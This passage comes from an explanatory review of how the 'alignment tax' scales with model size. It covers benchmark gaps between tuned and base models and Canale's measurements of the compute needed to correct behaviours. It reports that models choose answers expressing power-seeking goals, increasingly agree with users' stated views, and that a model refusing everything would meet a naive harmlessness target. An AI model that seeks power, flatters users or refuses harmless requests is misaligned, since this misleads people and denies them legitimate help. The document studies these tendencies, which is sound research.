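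The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points. Two different programs graded the Math-500 answers.

| | GSM8K, eight examples | GSM8K, no examples | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +2.6 | −1.7 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | −3.2 | −14.5 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| LLaMA3-3B | +7.4 | +5.2 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.1 | −29.7 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
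| Qwen3-14B | +1.2 | −30.7 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3-70B | −3.9 | −32.7 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.3 | −26.7 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.1 | −31.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The two LLaMA3 figures above come from different tests. On Math-500, tuning still improved the 70B model by 7 points, but it improved the 3B model by 38, so within this pair the benefit of tuning does shrink with size. The Qwen3 results depend heavily on the grading program. The tuned 14B model trails its base version by 10.8 points under one program and 0.8 under the other, mostly because the programs have different rules for how an answer must be formatted.

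Much of the change since 2022 comes from what "tuning" now includes. Anthropic's human feedback contained conversations about general topics and was not designed to teach mathematics. Developers now tune their models on large curated sets of worked problems, so a small model can learn to solve problems that its base version could not. A large base model has less to gain because it has often learned the same skill in pretraining. The four largest base models already scored above 95% on GSM8K with examples, which left almost no room for improvement. The difference between a tuned model and its base version therefore combines the loss from becoming an assistant with the gain from extra training in mathematics.

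The decoding methods also favored the base models, because varied attempts raise pass@20. Base models started each attempt with a different first token and then always took the most likely next one, so the attempts could differ widely. Tuned models drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the samples nearly identical. At that temperature, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two candidate tokens become 99.97% and 0.03%.

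Suppose a base model and a tuned model each have a 10% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. With 20 independent attempts, the base model succeeds 1 − 0.9²⁰ of the time, or 88%. If the tuned model writes the same solution 20 times, it still succeeds only 10% of the time. Real attempts fall somewhere between these extremes, but a base model could be more likely to succeed within 20 attempts even if it were less likely to succeed in one.

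The GSM8K results without examples look unreliable for another reason. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8% and the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 67.6%, though Kimi-K2 has more than a thousand times as many parameters. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in a strict data format, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. With eight examples, Kimi-K2 rose to 95.8%. The low scores without examples probably reflect the prompt and the required format more than a lack of mathematical ability.

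In Anthropic's tests, solved examples mainly helped the base models and erased the assistants' lead, whereas here they mainly helped the tuned models and erased the base models' lead. In both cases the examples helped the models that the zero-shot setup had put at a disadvantage, and the remaining gap was small. The few-shot column is therefore the best guide in the table, and it shows modest gains for most models up to 14B and small losses above that.

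The same paper also tests clinical calculations, but the data look doubtful. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and LLaMA3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which is hard to explain except by a copying error. The paper also reports that tuned models did much worse on altered versions of hard problems, with Kimi-K2 falling from 94.2% to 76.3%. The models may have memorized solutions, but the paper gives the drop only for tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning or pretraining was responsible.

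Better pretraining data can also make parameter counts hard to compare between families. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared reasoning and truthfulness scores across 63 base models from 16 families. In models below about 3.5 billion parameters the two abilities tended to trade off, and in larger ones they rose together. The uncertainty range for that threshold, 2.9 to 13.4 billion, nearly matches the gap in which Anthropic's crossover falls. But Amin studied base models without assistant training, so the threshold isn't direct evidence about an alignment tax. The threshold also changed with the training data. In the Phi family, which trained on carefully selected text, a 1B model matched ordinary web-trained models of 10B. If a crossover size depends on data in the same way, Anthropic's figure of about 10 billion parameters wouldn't carry over to families like Phi.

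### Measuring the tax at a fixed level of safety

Canale's proposal to train every model to the same safety target would make such comparisons fairer. In his paper of October 2026, he models the "burden" that a model of size N must bear to meet the target as

B(N) = a × N^α

The burden can be the number of failures that testers find, the training needed to reach the target, or the capability lost in reaching it. He would express lost capability as training compute. In a hypothetical example, a model's score falls from 40% to 38% as it reaches the target, and results from other models in its family indicate that a model pretrained with 20% less compute would also score 38%. The tax is then 20% of the pretraining compute.

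A model that refuses every request would meet a simple harmlessness target, so Canale also adds limits to the target on refusals of harmless requests and on lost capability.

His review sorts earlier findings by whether a problem gets worse or better as models grow. For the alignment tax, he lists Anthropic's two papers under "better with scale", adds the flat result on Lambada as mixed evidence, and leaves the "worse" column empty. He mentions InstructGPT's losses and notes that mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced them. But OpenAI's appendix shows that losses from plain RLHF grew with model size, and this result belongs in the "worse" column. He also cautions that most comparisons in his review cover only two to five model sizes.

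Canale's first measurement used public data on Pythia models that other researchers had turned into classifiers, for example to detect spam, and then trained to resist inputs designed to fool them. The models came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, more slowly than pretraining compute, and fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Every run, even on the smallest models, met the target with accuracy on ordinary inputs within two points of its starting value. A spam classifier has only one skill that this training could damage, though, while an assistant has many. The researchers also trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, so the training procedure changed with size.

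For his main experiment, Canale registered his methods in advance and trained Qwen2.5 base models at seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. He froze each model's own parameters and trained a small add-on, whose parameter count was 0.3% of the model's at 72B and under 2% at 0.5B. Training stopped once a model met its target at two checks in a row.

| Behavior to correct | Target | Rate before training, from 0.5B to 72B | Growth of compute needed |
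|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer over a true one | 10% or less | Fell from 53% to 12% | N^−0.05 |
| Choosing answers that express risky goals, such as seeking power | 5% or less | 37% to 48% throughout | N^0.48 |
| Agreeing with a view that the user has stated | 55% or less | Rose from 61% to 96% | N^0.89 |

An exponent of 0.48 means a model 144 times larger needs about 11 times the compute. Each training example takes more compute on a larger model, so the larger model needs roughly a thirteenth as many examples. For agreeing with users, the uncertainty was too large to tell whether compute grows more slowly than model size, and adding two more runs at 72B moved the exponent only to 0.83.

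The result on false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest model started at 12% and needed only a small reduction to reach 10%. When Canale instead required every model to halve its starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57, with a range too wide to classify.

He also warns against extrapolating from small models. If the total burden is a sum of several power laws, the steepest one eventually dominates. In an invented example, the burden is N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5. It grows roughly as N^0.51 around N = 1, as N^1.0 around N = 100, and as N^1.49 around N = 10,000. Extrapolating from only the small sizes would badly underestimate the burden at the large ones. In his own data, the growth rates for false answers and risky goals also rose toward 1 at the largest sizes.

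These exponents measure effort, not lost capability. He comes closest to measuring the alignment tax with a safeguard that counted a checkpoint as meeting its target only if its accuracy on 500 MMLU questions stayed within two points of the starting value. Only the 0.5B model lost capability while he corrected it, so it met its target in only one of six runs on false answers and risky goals. When he repeated both experiments on Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B, the smallest model again fell short and never met either target.

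A loss confined to the smallest model matches the direction of Anthropic's result, but the change came at a much smaller size, below 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen2.5. This doesn't mean modern families have a lower crossover, because Canale's corrections were far lighter than RLHF. Each targeted one narrow behavior in two-choice questions and often used no more than a few hundred examples. A drop of one or two points on 500 questions is also hard to distinguish from chance, so the larger models could have had a small alignment tax that the safeguard was not designed to detect.
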